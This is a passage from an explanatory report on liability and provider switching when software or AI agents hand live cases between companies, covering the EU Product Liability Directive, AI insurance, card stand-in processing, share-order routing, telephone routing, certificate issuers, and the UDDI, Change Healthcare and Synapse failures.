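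The companies can settle most of this between themselves in advance. The second assessor could mark each fact in the file as either checked or accepted from the first assessor without checking. It would be liable for the facts it had checked, and for the others only if it should have noticed an error. The first assessor would guarantee its own findings, and the guarantee would continue after its task ended. A framework contract can impose these rules on the whole pool at once. An assessor from outside the pool, engaged on Wednesday, would have to agree to them while the driver waited, and would have no guarantee to rely on if the first assessor had never given one.

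The insurer may not recover its full loss even when fault is clearly divided. Suppose it has to pay 12,000 euros and a court attributes 60 per cent of the fault to the first assessor (7,200 euros) and 40 per cent to the second (4,800 euros). If the first assessor's contract limits its liability to 2,000 euros, the insurer recovers 6,800 euros and bears the remaining 5,200 itself. The insurer should include that shortfall in L, its loss from a wrong result, when it applies the rule for switching. It should also spend more on re-checking the first assessor's work when the cap is low.

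### What the new Product Liability Directive adds

The cyclist has no contract with anyone in the chain, so product liability may be her best route. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers older ones. Member states had until the same date to write the new rules into national law.

Under the new Directive, software is a product, whether a company installs it or provides it over a network. A manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defect even if it was not careless. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can recover the whole amount from any of them and leave them to share the cost. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They may also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity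 makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

These rules would help when a second assessor inherits the first one's mistake. Suppose the first assessor's image software missed obvious damage and the second assessor's software failed to flag that nobody had inspected the axle. If both programs were defective and contributed to the accident, the cyclist could claim full compensation from either manufacturer.

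The Directive compensates people for injury, for damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and for the loss of private data, but not for purely financial loss. The insurer therefore could not use it to recover an overpayment, nor could the driver use it if software wrongly rejected her claim. The Directive also requires the product to be defective, and software that correctly passed on a human inspector's wrong finding was probably not defective.

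Many of the harms a claims service can cause are financial, so most victims of a bad handover would still have to rely on contract or negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims involving AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### What liability insurers offer and exclude

An assessor's promise to pay is more useful if an insurer backs it, but liability insurers are dividing over whether to cover AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for the American market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for policies covering company directors and professional errors. It applies to AI used by any person or entity, so an assessor whose policy includes it might lose cover because of a subcontractor's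 system.

Others sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has offered insurance for the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, Armilla launched a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London that covers losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. The system is assessed before it is insured. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company links its insurance for AI agents to an audit against a standard it helped develop.

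These products suit a pool because the underwriter can examine a named system before it takes cases. The insurer could require such cover for admission, with a minimum amount and a duty to report cancellation. With open selection, software would need to be able to verify a certificate of cover within minutes, including whether the cover applied to this type of claim and to the model then in use.

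Another gap arises because professional liability policies often pay only for claims made while the policy is in force. The axle breaks two months after the handover, and the first assessor may have let its policy lapse by then. The framework contract should therefore require assessors to keep their cover for some years after their last case, although a bankrupt company may not comply.

### Whether a victim can always find a defendant

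Lawyers who consider existing law sufficient can argue that software is a tool. UNCITRAL's guide takes this position, stating that an automated system has no legal personality and that the party using it bears the risk of its output. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for wrong advice from its website's chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Businesses have also used subcontractors for centuries, and each company can sue the one it hired, whether software or people did the work. Special rules for software could produce different legal results for the same mistake, depending on whether a clerk or a program made it.

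Some laws already keep one company responsible for a chain of providers. Under DORA, a financial firm remains fully responsible for its legal duties when it uses outside providers. Under the GDPR, a processor remains liable to the controller for its sub-processor's failures. Where a controller and its processors are responsible for the same damage, the affected person can claim full compensation from any of them.

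The opposing argument concerns people who cannot rely on those statutes or on a contract. In English and American law, a company is generally not liable for the negligence of an independent contractor. The insurer could tell the cyclist that it had chosen a competent assessor, and the assessor could say the same about its parts buyer. The second assessor would blame the first. The cyclist might have to examine the records of four companies before she knew whom to sue, and one of them might be abroad or bankrupt. UNCITRAL's guide acknowledges that courts may struggle to apply existing rules when nobody can explain an AI system's output or trace its origin. Open selection makes this worse because the chain may include a company that nobody has properly identified.

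Each argument is right about a different victim. The driver has a policy and an obvious party to sue first, and software in the chain changes little for her as long as the insurer cannot exclude its responsibility in the small print. The cyclist can claim under the new Directive if defective software injured her. An outsider with a purely financial loss is in the weakest position, such as a garage that turned away other customers because of a booking nobody will honour. The garage may have no contract with the insurer, no claim under the Directive and no way to find out which assessor cancelled.

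Legislators could close much of that gap by making the operator that starts a chain of delegation liable first for losses to outsiders, with a right to recover the money from the other companies in the chain. An insurer that starts a chain is easier to find than its subcontractors and can demand guarantees from them. The rule would make delegation more expensive and might persuade insurers to keep more work in-house. But it would also give them a financial reason, missing from the earlier calculation, to replace a provider that harms other people.

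## Networks where machines already pass live cases between companies

If a bank's computers are down when a customer pays in a shop, the card network can approve the payment in the bank's place, and the bank bears any loss on a payment it would have refused. The industry calls this stand-in processing. Share orders, telephone calls and web certificates also move between companies without anyone building a link or drafting a contract for each transfer.

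These networks suggest the hypothesis that such switching needs a pool of providers that people have approved, a case narrow enough to fit a standard form, and a rulebook that assigns the losses. The need for a rulebook is the weakest part of this hypothesis.

### A card payment while the bank is offline

The live case in a card payment is a request to charge one amount to one card. PYMNTS's *How AI Helps Visa ‘Step In’ (Smartly) When Issuers Go Offline* describes the usual path. The shop sends the card data to its bank, called the acquirer, which sends a request to the card network. The network forwards the request to the issuer, the bank that gave the customer the card.

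The card number determines which bank must answer, so software cannot choose the issuer, but it can substitute another system's answer. Under Mastercard's *Transaction Processing Rules* (2025), a request that the issuer does not answer in time goes to the network's stand-in system or to an alternate provider the issuer has named. Visa has a similar system for planned and unplanned outages. According to Nilson Report's *Visa Adds Artificial Intelligence to Stand-In Processing*, every issuer on Visa's network has this backup and it works in milliseconds, although after a time-out the customer has already waited until the deadline.

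Issuers set the limits for stand-in processing, but Mastercard requires these to be at least as high as its own defaults. An issuer therefore cannot opt out by setting its limit to zero.

Suppose the driver with the dented car pays the garage 180 euros for the part of the repair her policy does not cover. She has 150 euros in her account and no overdraft, so her bank would refuse the payment if it could. The figures are invented, but the rules on limits, deadlines and liability are Mastercard's.

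1. At 17:00 on Friday, the garage's terminal requests 180 euros. The request passes through the acquirer and the network to the driver's bank, whose system has been down since 16:50.
2. Eight seconds later, the deadline passes and the network sends the request to stand-in.
3. The stand-in system checks a code that the card's chip generated for this payment. It then compares the amount with the bank's limit of 500 euros per card per day. It can't see the driver's balance.
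4. The payment is within the limit, so the system approves it and the garage hands over the car.
5. At 17:40, the bank's system returns and receives a notice of the approval. It finds only 150 euros in the account.
6. The bank disagrees with the decision but has to honour it, because an issuer is liable for every transaction that stand-in authorises. It places a hold on the account.
7. On Monday, the acquirer presents the 180 euros for payment. The bank pays, the driver's account falls to minus 30 euros, and the bank has to recover that sum from her.

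The acquirer, on the garage's side, also has a deadline and must present a final authorisation like this one within seven days. After that, the approved amount counts as zero and the bank may demand its money back through a chargeback, the network's procedure for reversing a payment. This deadline does not affect chargeback rights for fraud, so the bank might still have had a claim if a thief had used the card.

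If the driver had already spent 400 euros through stand-in that day, the system would have refused the 180 euros even if she had 5,000 in her account. The refusal would have ended the request, so the bank could not have approved it later. The driver would have had to use another card or ask the garage to try again.

A bank might prefer to refuse all payments while it is offline. If stand-in processing approved 20,000 payments averaging 40 euros during an hour's outage, and the bank never recovered 1 per cent of the money, it would lose 8,000 euros. Its fees would be only 1,600 euros at 0.2 per cent of each payment, the EU's ceiling for consumer debit cards. But if the bank refused the payments, customers would be stranded and shops would lose sales. The compulsory limits address the problem in the last row of the earlier switching table, where a company had no financial reason to prevent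 harm to others.

The stand-in system usually has less information than the bank. In 2020 Visa announced a model that bases decisions on the cardholder's past purchases, not only on fixed rules for a whole group of cards. Digital Transactions reports that in Visa's tests the model matched the issuer's probable decision 95 per cent of the time. That figure means little without knowing what share of payments issuers approve. If they approve 95 per cent, a program that approved every payment would match them just as often. Mastercard advertises a feature that raises stand-in approval rates by 20 per cent, but that figure also does not show how many of the extra approvals were right.

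The messages record much of what happened. *Stand-in Details*, a code list from the payment processor Fiserv, has codes for recurring payments and refunds that stand-in handled. Since October 2025, Mastercard has required acquirers to repeat a single identifier in later messages about the same payment, such as reversals. This identifier serves the same purpose that the claim number had to serve when the insurer moved its claim between assessors. The record has gaps, however. Galileo, another processor, lists one kind of technical refusal for which Visa's system does not generate a stand-in notice.

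People do their work before and after the payment. They license and connect the bank, set its limits, and give the network 24 hours' notice of planned downtime and five business days' notice of routing changes. They handle disputes afterwards, and they also monitor reliability. For cash machines and Maestro debit cards, a bank whose system fails on more than 2 per cent of transactions for two months in a row may have to pay $15,000 for a first occurrence.

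### A share order in search of the best price

Software has a real choice of provider when it handles a share order. The live case is an instruction to buy or sell a number of shares, often with a price limit, and 17 American exchanges compete for it. In 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the order protection rule, or Rule 611, which normally bars a trading venue from filling an order at a worse price than the best one displayed on another exchange. According to the SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026), a venue that can't match that price can cancel the order and return it to the broker, or route it to a venue that will match the price.

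Suppose a broker's software wants to buy 500 shares at no more than 50.01 dollars each. Exchange A offers 200 shares at 50.00 dollars, and exchange B offers 300 at 50.01. The software can send an order to each exchange at once. B may fill its order without checking A's price, because the broker has marked the orders to show that it is also ordering the lower-priced shares at A.

Another buyer gets to A first, leaving only 150 shares. To have its prices protected, an exchange must accept orders marked "immediate or cancel". It must fill what it can of such an order at once, cancel the rest without passing it on, and report what it did. The broker's software then needs to carry forward only one number, the 50 shares it has yet to buy. It can send an order for them to a third exchange without the risk that A is still trying to fill them.

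Routers now act in far less than a second, but the rule exempts a trade if its price would have been acceptable at any point in the preceding second.

A "self-help" exception lets brokers and venues disregard the prices of an exchange with system problems. But the exception doesn't help when an exchange stops responding before confirming an order, because resending the order could duplicate it, as with the insurer's claim.

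Losing track of completed work can be very costly. In August 2012, a faulty order router at the trading firm Knight Capital kept sending orders to the market after it had filled its customers' orders. It turned 212 customer orders into about four million trades in 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than 460 million dollars.

Knight bore that loss itself. When an exchange is at fault, its rules usually limit what it pays. After technical failures disrupted Facebook's first day of trading in 2012, Nasdaq needed a special rule change to offer its members up to $62 million.

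Exchanges need the SEC's approval to join this pool. In practice, the rule has made brokers connect to every exchange, either by joining it or by going through another firm. *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026) cites an SEC estimate that full connection costs a broker about 5.7 million dollars a year. Ten of the exchanges each handle less than 1 per cent of trading by value.

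That cost is one reason the SEC proposed in June 2026 to repeal the rule. The agency argues that automated connections have made the rule unnecessary and that brokers would still owe customers best execution, meaning the most favourable terms reasonably available. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, urged the SEC to keep the rule because repeal could hurt retail investors and public exchanges, according to Finance Magnates' *The SEC Wants to Scrap a 20-Year Stock Rule*.

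The rule was still in force in October 2026, when the SEC's trading director expected a decision in the first quarter of 2027. Lyudvig (2026) also reports in *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms* that changes could come early that year.

Repeal would show how much of this switching happens only because the rule requires it. The SEC expects a modest effect. Gayed cites estimates that about four small or mid-sized brokers would disconnect from each of five small exchanges, and that each broker would save about $307,000 a year per exchange. If those estimates are right, most brokers would choose to stay connected to a large pool of exchanges.

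Brokers and exchanges also report the history of orders to a central database, the Consolidated Audit Trail, so regulators can follow an order from one company to the next and check the companies' records against each other. In November the SEC (2026) proposed taking direct control of the database while collecting substantially the same information.

### A telephone call that takes another route

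In a phone network, the live case is the attempt to connect a call. The caller's carrier looks up which company serves the number and may hand the call to an intermediate carrier. The caller's carrier uses software that ranks possible routes by price and quality and tries the next one if the first fails.

Many networks set up calls with the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP), an internet standard. A 503 reply means a service is unavailable, so another route may work, while a 486 reply means the line is busy, which another carrier could not change. Software that received a plain "failed" in both cases, as Corti's clients can in one of its two formats, would waste its next attempt when the line was busy. If no reply arrives, SIP's default timer expires after 32 seconds, though carriers can set shorter timers. An explicit refusal lets the software try again almost immediately.

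Switching stops once the call is connected. If a carrier in the middle then fails, the conversation usually ends and somebody has to redial.

The check is also less reliable than it seems. Some intermediate carriers used to play a ringing tone to the caller before the distant telephone had begun to ring, so the caller waited and the first carrier had less reason to try another route. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) banned this in 2013. A2A has the same weakness, since an agent can mark a task it has not started as "working".

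False ringing was part of a wider problem with calls to rural areas. Long-distance carriers chose cheap intermediaries, which passed calls on to others, and many calls never arrived. A US law signed in 2018 requires intermediate carriers to register with the FCC and meet quality standards. Large long-distance carriers may use only registered intermediaries, and FCC rules require them to monitor the ones they hire and deal with poor performance.

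Registration is a much less thorough check than an insurer would make of an assessor. The caller's carrier signs contracts with its direct partners but may not know the companies further along the chain. The regulator can still exclude a company from large parts of the network at once. In August 2025, the FCC removed more than 1,200 providers from a database of measures against illegal automated calls, and other carriers then had to stop accepting calls directly from them.

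Contracts between carriers set prices and deal with disputes. A caller whose call fails seldom receives compensation and tries again. The carriers' staff negotiate the contracts, test routes and investigate complaints, but they do not choose a route for each call.

### A web certificate from a second issuer

Web certificates tie a connection to a domain name. Website operators used to buy them by hand, but the Automatic Certificate Management Environment (ACME), an internet standard since 2019, lets software obtain them. In December 2025, the non-profit issuer Let's Encrypt reported that it often issued ten million certificates a day.

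The live case is a request for a certificate for a domain. The web server's software opens an account with the issuer, accepts its terms and places an order. The issuer sets a challenge, such as publishing a specified value at a fixed address on the website. If the issuer finds the value there, the software submits a public key and the issuer returns a signed certificate. The process often takes less than a minute.

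Caddy, a free web server program, can switch to a second certificate issuer when the first fails. If Let's Encrypt does not issue a certificate, Caddy tries again, using a different kind of challenge where it can. It can then try ZeroSSL. If that also fails, Caddy keeps trying for up to 30 days, waiting progressively longer between attempts, up to a day.

Renewal normally begins well before the old certificate expires, about 30 days ahead for one that lasts 90 days. The renewal software can therefore wait out an outage of several hours at an issuer without any effect on visitors.

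The second issuer sets its own challenge and checks the domain from the beginning, rather than continuing the first issuer's work. The software does not have to stop the first issuer, because two valid certificates for the same website do no harm, unlike two inspections booked for one car.

The switch can still fail if no one has prepared for it. Some issuers require a person to have opened an account beforehand. A domain's owner can also publish a list of the issuers allowed to serve it, and any issuer not on the list must refuse.

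The makers of the main browsers admit issuers to the pool, using annual audits and common rules. Most website operators never investigate an issuer themselves. The browser makers can also expel an issuer. In 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a long-established issuer, after Entrust had a series of compliance failures.

This network has the easiest acceptance test of the four. Software can verify a certificate's signature, domain name, dates and public key in a fraction of a second. Public logs also help domain owners find certificates they never requested.

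A mistake by the issuer can still create urgent work for its customers. In July 2024, DigiCert found that it had not properly validated the domains on about 83,000 certificates. Industry rules required it to revoke them within 24 hours. Many customers could not replace their certificates in time, and one went to court to delay the revocation.

People who rely on a false certificate are the least protected. In 2011, an intruder at the Dutch issuer DigiNotar created hundreds of false certificates, including one that somebody used to intercept Google traffic in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates and the company went bankrupt, but neither helped the people whose messages the attackers had read.

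### The four networks against the seven conditions

| Condition | Card payments | Share orders | Telephone calls | Web certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared description of the case | Card, amount and standard replies | Share, quantity and price limit | Number and standard failure codes | Domain name and public key |
| Provider that can be found and identified | Card-number files that acquirers must update within six days | Registered exchanges with public prices | Number databases, contracts and registers | Issuers that browsers trust |
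| Authority that can be passed and withdrawn | Limits set before the outage | An order whose unfilled part lapses at once | A connection request that the carrier can cancel | Proof of control over the domain |
| Affordable acceptance test | Chip code and limit first, amount at settlement | Price and quantity | Ringing and an answer, though ringing can be false | Signature, name, dates and key |
| Portable case state | A notice to the returning bank | The number of shares left | None; the attempt starts again | None; the order starts again |
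| Terms, payment and liability | One rulebook; the issuer answers for stand-in | Duties set by regulation; exchanges limit their liability | Contracts between neighbouring carriers | Standard terms, usually with little liability |
| Substitute with spare capacity | The network's own system | Other exchanges with shares on offer | Other routes with free lines | Another issuer, and weeks in which to retry |
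| Degree of delegation | Fixed link with one reserve | Approved pool | Approved pool at the first step, looser beyond it | Approved pool that browser makers admit |

None of the networks uses open selection, but they differ from a simple approved pool in two ways. Stand-in has only one reserve for a given payment, and a rule sends the payment there without comparing providers, so it is closer to a fixed link with an emergency backup than to a pool. In the telephone network, a call can reach a company that the first carrier has never dealt with. Registration puts some limits on that company, but it isn't approval by the carrier whose customer is waiting.

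All four networks fit the second part of the hypothesis, a narrow standard case, because each case fits into a few fields and has a small set of possible outcomes. This also explains how two of the networks can move a case that has already begun. A returning bank can take over an approved payment from one notice, and an exchange can take over a partly filled order once the broker has subtracted the shares already bought. Calls and certificate requests start again instead, as does a request that software moves between hosts of a language model.

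Only card payments fully support the third part, a rulebook for losses. Share trading has detailed duties but leaves many losses with whoever suffers them, and telephone and certificate users often get no compensation. Those networks can manage without it because most failures are easily fixed by trying again, and the threat of exclusion gives providers a reason to behave well. The harm from a false certificate can't easily be fixed by trying again, so its victims have little protection.

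Spare capacity is the condition that all four meet least reliably. A stand-in system cannot help if the network itself fails. On 1 June 2018, a faulty switch in one of Visa's data centres disrupted payments across Europe for about ten hours, and roughly 5.2 million transactions failed. When an exchange goes offline, its sellers' offers also become unavailable, so buyers may find fewer shares at a good price on the remaining exchanges.

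### How much of this carries over to agents

An optimist could argue that agents don't need such narrow cases. Older software required a fixed field for every fact, but a language model can read an inspector's notes in whatever form they arrive. A group of insurers might then build a network for damage claims without first agreeing on hundreds of codes.

Agents would probably reduce the work of translating between companies. But the codes in these networks also define what an answer commits each company to. An "approved" payment, for example, obliges the issuer to pay. A2A does not define what a word such as "assessed" commits a company to, and an agent cannot create that commitment by interpreting the word well, so people would have to agree on it in advance.

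Checking estimates is a greater obstacle. A broker can see which of two prices is lower, but two competent assessors can price the same dent differently without either being wrong. The insurer would need an accepted range or a third opinion before its software could treat an unusual estimate as a reason to switch assessors.

A claims network would also have less data for judging performance. Mastercard's 2 per cent failure limit works because a bank's system handles thousands of transactions a month. For an assessor with 40 claims a month, 2 per cent is less than one claim, so a single failure would exceed the limit without showing much about the assessor. The network would have to combine results over longer periods or from several insurers.

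Stand-in is still a useful model for a claims service because the substitute does not have to do the whole job. If an assessor stopped responding, a reserve system could approve towing up to 150 euros and a courtesy car for three days, under limits the assessor had accepted beforehand, and leave the estimate until the assessor returned. The assessor would be liable to the insurer for these decisions, just as a bank pays for payments approved in its absence. But a failed assessor may never return, as a bank normally does, so the insurer would need a deposit or a guarantee to collect the money.

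Other parts of the claim could go through separate networks. Orders for standard parts, garage bookings and payments have clear terms and are simple to check, so software could move them between approved companies much as it does with share orders. If the garage cancelled Friday's inspection, the claims service could book the next garage on its list within seconds.

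## Three cases in which switching provider failed

Three well-documented failures test the seven conditions harder than networks in which people had prepared substitutes beforehand. In the early 2000s, technology companies opened a public directory in which software was supposed to find unfamiliar suppliers, and closed it within five years. In 2024, a cyberattack cut many American hospitals off from the company that forwarded their claims. That year, a company that kept account records for finance apps also went bankrupt, and nobody could take over its work.

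### A public directory of web services

At the time, a web service meant a program that other companies' programs could call over the internet using standard messages. In September 2000, IBM, Microsoft and Ariba, a maker of purchasing software, proposed Universal Description, Discovery and Integration (UDDI), a standard for directories of these services. The public directory, the UDDI Business Registry, opened in May 2001 with free sites at IBM and Microsoft. Toufic Boubez, who helped write the specification, told eWeek that companies would assemble their systems from such services, at design time or while the systems were running. Open selection requires finding a supplier while the system is running.

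Papazoglou (2008), in *Web Services*, describes an entry in the registry as having three parts. The "white pages" gave a company's address and contacts, the "yellow pages" classified it by industry, and the "green pages" described its services in technical terms. Suppose an insurer in 2003 wanted to find a damage assessor this way:

1. An assessment company registers, lists its service with a web address, and names the technical interface that the service follows.
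2. The insurer's program asks the registry for companies in the right industry whose services follow that interface.
3. The registry returns a list, and the program fetches the web address of one of the services.
4. The program sends the claim to that address, using the fields that the interface prescribes.

The program could do this without new human design only if an engineer had already written it to use that interface. UDDI did not guarantee that assessors shared an interface.

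UDDI's designers also planned for failures. A program could keep the last address it had used and ask the registry for the current one if a call failed. An assessor could therefore move its customers to backup computers by editing its registry entry. But the entry belonged to one company, so this did not help an insurer whose assessor had closed.

Version 2 of the UDDI standard defined about 40 messages for searching the registry and publishing to it (von Riegen, Bellwood and colleagues, 2002, *UDDI Version 2.03 Data Structure Reference*). UDDI therefore had the common registry interface that A2A still lacks, but companies had to settle prices and terms elsewhere.

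An older design made choosing a provider part of the exchange. In the Contract Net protocol, which the computer scientist Reid Smith published in 1980, a computer with a task to give away announces it with its requirements and a deadline for bids. Computers that can do the work submit bids. The announcer chooses a bidder, which later reports the result. Smith intended the protocol for computers that cooperate on one problem, so bidders, unlike the companies listed in a public registry, had no reason to exaggerate what they could do.

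In December 2005, IBM, Microsoft and SAP, which by then ran the registry's sites, announced that they would close it on 12 January 2006. They wrote that the registry had achieved its goals (*UDDI Business Registry Shutdown and Transition*, archived by OASIS, the standards body then in charge of UDDI). According to Computerwoche's *Microsoft, IBM, SAP discontinue UDDI registry effort*, Microsoft described the goal as proving that the specification was robust and that different companies' registries could work together. In their Q&A, also archived by OASIS, the operators called the site a "demonstration registry".

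That description is much more modest than Boubez's at the launch, when he called the registry an essential part of the future of computing. The blog post *Shutdown of UDDI Public Registry* (2005), published on Microsoft's site, offers another explanation. It accepts that the registries had worked together, but describes the closure as a tragedy of the commons. By this account, nobody funded the public registry directly, so nobody governed it or checked the quality of its entries, and anyone could publish.

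Another possible reason is weak demand: few companies may have wanted software to choose an unfamiliar supplier for them, even from a well-kept list. *Milestones* (2006), a chronology on a UDDI community site, presents the closure as the last step in a shift towards use within enterprises. Companies could run private registries and decide who could publish in them, which made these registries closer to an approved pool. The shift is consistent with both poor quality and weak demand. Telling them apart would require knowing how many programs searched the public registry for a new supplier, and how many of those searches ended at a bad entry.

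The operators' explanation is consistent with both of these. They could prove that registries exchange entries correctly without learning whether an insurer would trust an assessor it found in a registry.

### Medical claims without a clearing house

A hospital in the United States usually sends its claims to a clearing house, which checks them, forwards each one to the right health insurer and returns the answers. Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, was one of the largest clearing houses. On 21 February 2024, it disconnected its systems after a ransomware attack. The American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Having Significant Disruptions on Patient Care, Hospitals’ Finance* (2024) explains that this affected patients as well as hospital finances, because the company's services included pharmacy transactions and checks on whether a patient was insured.

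Hospitals had some advantages that the insurer with the dented-car claim lacked. Federal law sets standard electronic formats for medical claims and payment notices, so a rival clearing house could read a hospital's files. The rivals were established companies, and health insurers normally send an electronic acknowledgement when they accept a claim. Even so, 67 per cent of the hospitals that answered the association's survey said switching clearing houses was difficult or very difficult.

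Enrolment was one obstacle. A clearing house generally cannot submit claims for a hospital until each health insurer has registered the new arrangement, including where to send payment notices. On 5 March, the US health department told providers who wanted to switch that they would need a new enrolment with Medicare's contractors, and said it had instructed the contractors to speed this up. Private insurers had their own procedures. Hospitals also needed a contract with the new clearing house and a connection between its systems and their billing software.

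Exclusive links were harder to get around. Some health insurers received electronic claims only through Change Healthcare, and some rival clearing houses used it to reach certain insurers. A hospital could therefore switch to a rival and still be unable to send some of its claims electronically. A similar problem arises when a backup assessor relies on the same computing supplier as the assessor it replaces.

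Claims already in transit needed separate treatment. A hospital could send a new claim by any route that worked, including another clearing house. But if it had sent a claim shortly before the outage and received no acknowledgement, it might not know whether the health insurer had the claim. Sending it again risked rejection as a duplicate, and waiting risked missing the filing deadline. If the insurer had already paid, the hospital might lack the notice showing which patients' bills the payment covered.

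Many hospitals used workarounds, such as paper claims or insurers' own websites. In MacKenzie's *Hospitals Report Significant Disruptions in Service Due to Change Healthcare Cyberattack*, 81 per cent found their workarounds only somewhat successful, and another 11 per cent found them unsuccessful. In the American Hospital Association's *AHA Survey*, 74 per cent of hospitals reported a direct effect on patient care, and nearly 40 per cent reported that patients struggled to get care because of delays in steps such as prior authorisation.

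The association sent the survey to all of the country's roughly 6,100 hospitals, and nearly 1,000, about one in six, answered between 9 and 12 March. Hospitals in trouble had more reason to reply, and the association was asking the government for help at the time. But even if every hospital that did not answer had found switching easy, about 670 hospitals, or one in nine nationally, would still have found it difficult. Fierce Healthcare published figures from the same survey, so its report is not separate confirmation.

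The 67 per cent figure measures perceived difficulty. It does not show how many hospitals tried to switch, how many succeeded or how long switching took. The length of the outage gives some idea of how quickly a hospital had to switch to benefit. Change Healthcare began to restore its main software for preparing claims on 18 March, 26 days after the attack. A hospital that needed a month to enrol elsewhere would have gained little by switching, although nobody could have known that in February.

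The survey also helps explain why so few hospitals had a reserve provider ready. Among hospitals that reported an effect on cash flow, nearly 60 per cent put the effect on revenue at a million dollars a day or more, and 44 per cent expected it to last another two to four months, according to MacKenzie. If a hospital's income arrives late but in full, then after 30 days at a million dollars a day it is waiting for 30 million dollars, and the average amount outstanding over the month is 15 million. Borrowing that average amount for the month at 8 per cent annual interest costs about 99,000 dollars. If the hospital expects such an outage once in 20 years, a reserve provider would save it roughly 5,000 dollars a year in interest, which is probably less than the cost of maintaining a second contract and dozens of enrolments.

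That calculation leaves out the main danger. A hospital with 20 million dollars in cash and no lender could not pay its staff after 20 days. Such a hospital should not rely on the switching rule, which uses only averages.

### Account records that nobody else could use

Synapse Financial Technologies connected banks to finance apps such as Yotta and Juno, which offered savings accounts but were not banks. The banks kept much of the money in pooled accounts "for the benefit of" the apps' customers. A bank could see how much was in the pool, but it needed Synapse's ledger to know each customer's balance, which was the live case here.

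Synapse served about 100 apps through four banks, and sometimes one bank received an app's deposits while another paid its withdrawals, according to *Chapter 11 Trustee’s Initial Status Report* (McWilliams, 2024). Jelena McWilliams, the trustee in Synapse's bankruptcy, had earlier led the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits.

When Synapse filed for bankruptcy on 22 April 2024, TabaPay, a payments company, had already agreed to buy its assets for 9.7 million dollars. The sale depended on a settlement between Synapse and Evolve Bank & Trust, one of the four banks, and TabaPay refused to go ahead when the settlement fell through. On 13 May, Evolve told the court that it had lost access to Synapse's computer systems and had frozen customers' accounts. On 24 May, Synapse ran out of money and dismissed all its employees.

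The banks then tried to work out the balances themselves. By 6 June, they had counted about $180 million in cash, $85 million less than the $265 million that the records of Synapse and the apps showed customers were owed. *Synapse Financial Technologies, Inc*, a summary by the US consumer finance regulator (CFPB), puts the shortfall between $60 million and $90 million. More than 100,000 customers lost access to their money, according to National Law Review's *When Your Bank Fails* (2026).

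The American Prospect reported that, for a single app, Yotta, Synapse said Evolve Bank held 111 million dollars of customers' money, while Evolve counted only 80 million.

### Why nobody could take over from Synapse

Parts of the ledger survived, but few people could interpret it. Evolve said it could not match its deposits to the ledger partly because it needed people who knew the system. The banks asked McWilliams, the trustee, whether Synapse had switched off automatic settlement payments around 8 May, whether it had reassigned customers' funds among the banks in the following days, and why some banks had large negative balances while others had none. Not all of the answers could be found in a copy of the database. McWilliams had no money to rehire former employees or pay forensic accountants, so she referred the banks' questions to Synapse's former chief executive.

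In early June, McWilliams, the trustee, thanked MongoDB, which hosted the ledger, for assurances that it would continue its service despite unpaid bills. On 18 June, MongoDB gave notice that it would end the service on 30 June, according to PYMNTS's *Synapse Trustee Fights to Retain Crucial Data*. McWilliams preserved copies of many of the records. In *Chapter 11 Trustee's Fifteenth Status Report*, McWilliams (2025) told the court that she then offered the data to federal and state regulators and to private companies, but none agreed to take it over because of the expense and complexity.

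A more basic problem was that the ledger showed more money than was available. McWilliams found that a shortfall appeared to have existed before the bankruptcy, though nobody had established its exact size or source. Even with a perfect copy of the ledger and all of Synapse's engineers, a successor would have had only 180 million dollars to cover the 265 million owed to customers. Someone would have had to supply the rest or decide which customers should bear the loss.

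No agreement had settled that decision in advance, and the banks proposed different solutions. AMG National Trust wanted permission to pay the customers on its own list in full. Evolve suggested combining the brokerage customers' cash from all the banks and letting the court or the trustee divide it. If the banks had divided the $180 million in proportion to recorded balances, every customer would have received about 68 cents on the dollar.

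How much customers received depended heavily on which bank Synapse's records had assigned them to. By February 2025, AMG had paid out $110.0 million of the $110.3 million it had held. The Reynolds Center's *The human cost of Synapse's collapse* (2025) reports that Evolve told one Yotta customer it had 69 cents of the roughly $30,100 he had deposited. The article's author had also lost access to their savings, and its figures come from interviews with customers, so they illustrate the worst outcomes rather than typical ones.

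AMG had an advantage in checking its list because nearly all the apps confirmed their customers' balances from their own records when it asked. This suggests that it helps to have a second copy of the records that does not depend on the failed provider. But AMG also had the cash to pay customers. In the months before the collapse, Synapse's brokerage subsidiary had moved about $650 million from Evolve to AMG and other banks, so AMG's high payout rate does not prove that better records made the difference.

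Deposit insurance did not cover the gap because none of the banks had failed. When a bank does fail, balances can move quickly. On 21 August 2026, Pennsylvania regulators closed Tioga-Franklin Savings Bank, which held about $67 million in deposits at mid-year. The FDIC arranged to transfer all its deposit accounts to another institution, at an estimated cost to the insurance fund of $5.5 million, according to National Law Review. The failed bank had its own customer records, the FDIC had authority over the transfer, and the fund could absorb a loss. Synapse's customers had none of these protections. An exit plan of the kind DORA requires might at least have made the banks attempt the reconciliation while Synapse still had staff.

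The court dismissed the bankruptcy case in November 2025 after the trustee had found no viable buyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Synapse Bankruptcy Dismissed After Fintech’s Failed Sale Effort* (2025). Banking Dive reported that many customers were still waiting for their money. Two months earlier, the court had approved a judgment requiring Synapse to pay a one-dollar penalty. This allowed the CFPB to compensate customers from a fund of penalties paid by other companies, and it allocated $46,248,291, according to Fintech Business Weekly's *CFPB Allocates $46 Million To Synapse/Evolve Victims In First-Ever Fintech Bailout*. That would cover about half to three-quarters of the shortfall the CFPB had estimated. In American Banker's *CFPB to refund $46 million to Synapse victims*, a former CFPB official welcomed the payment but considered the amount low.

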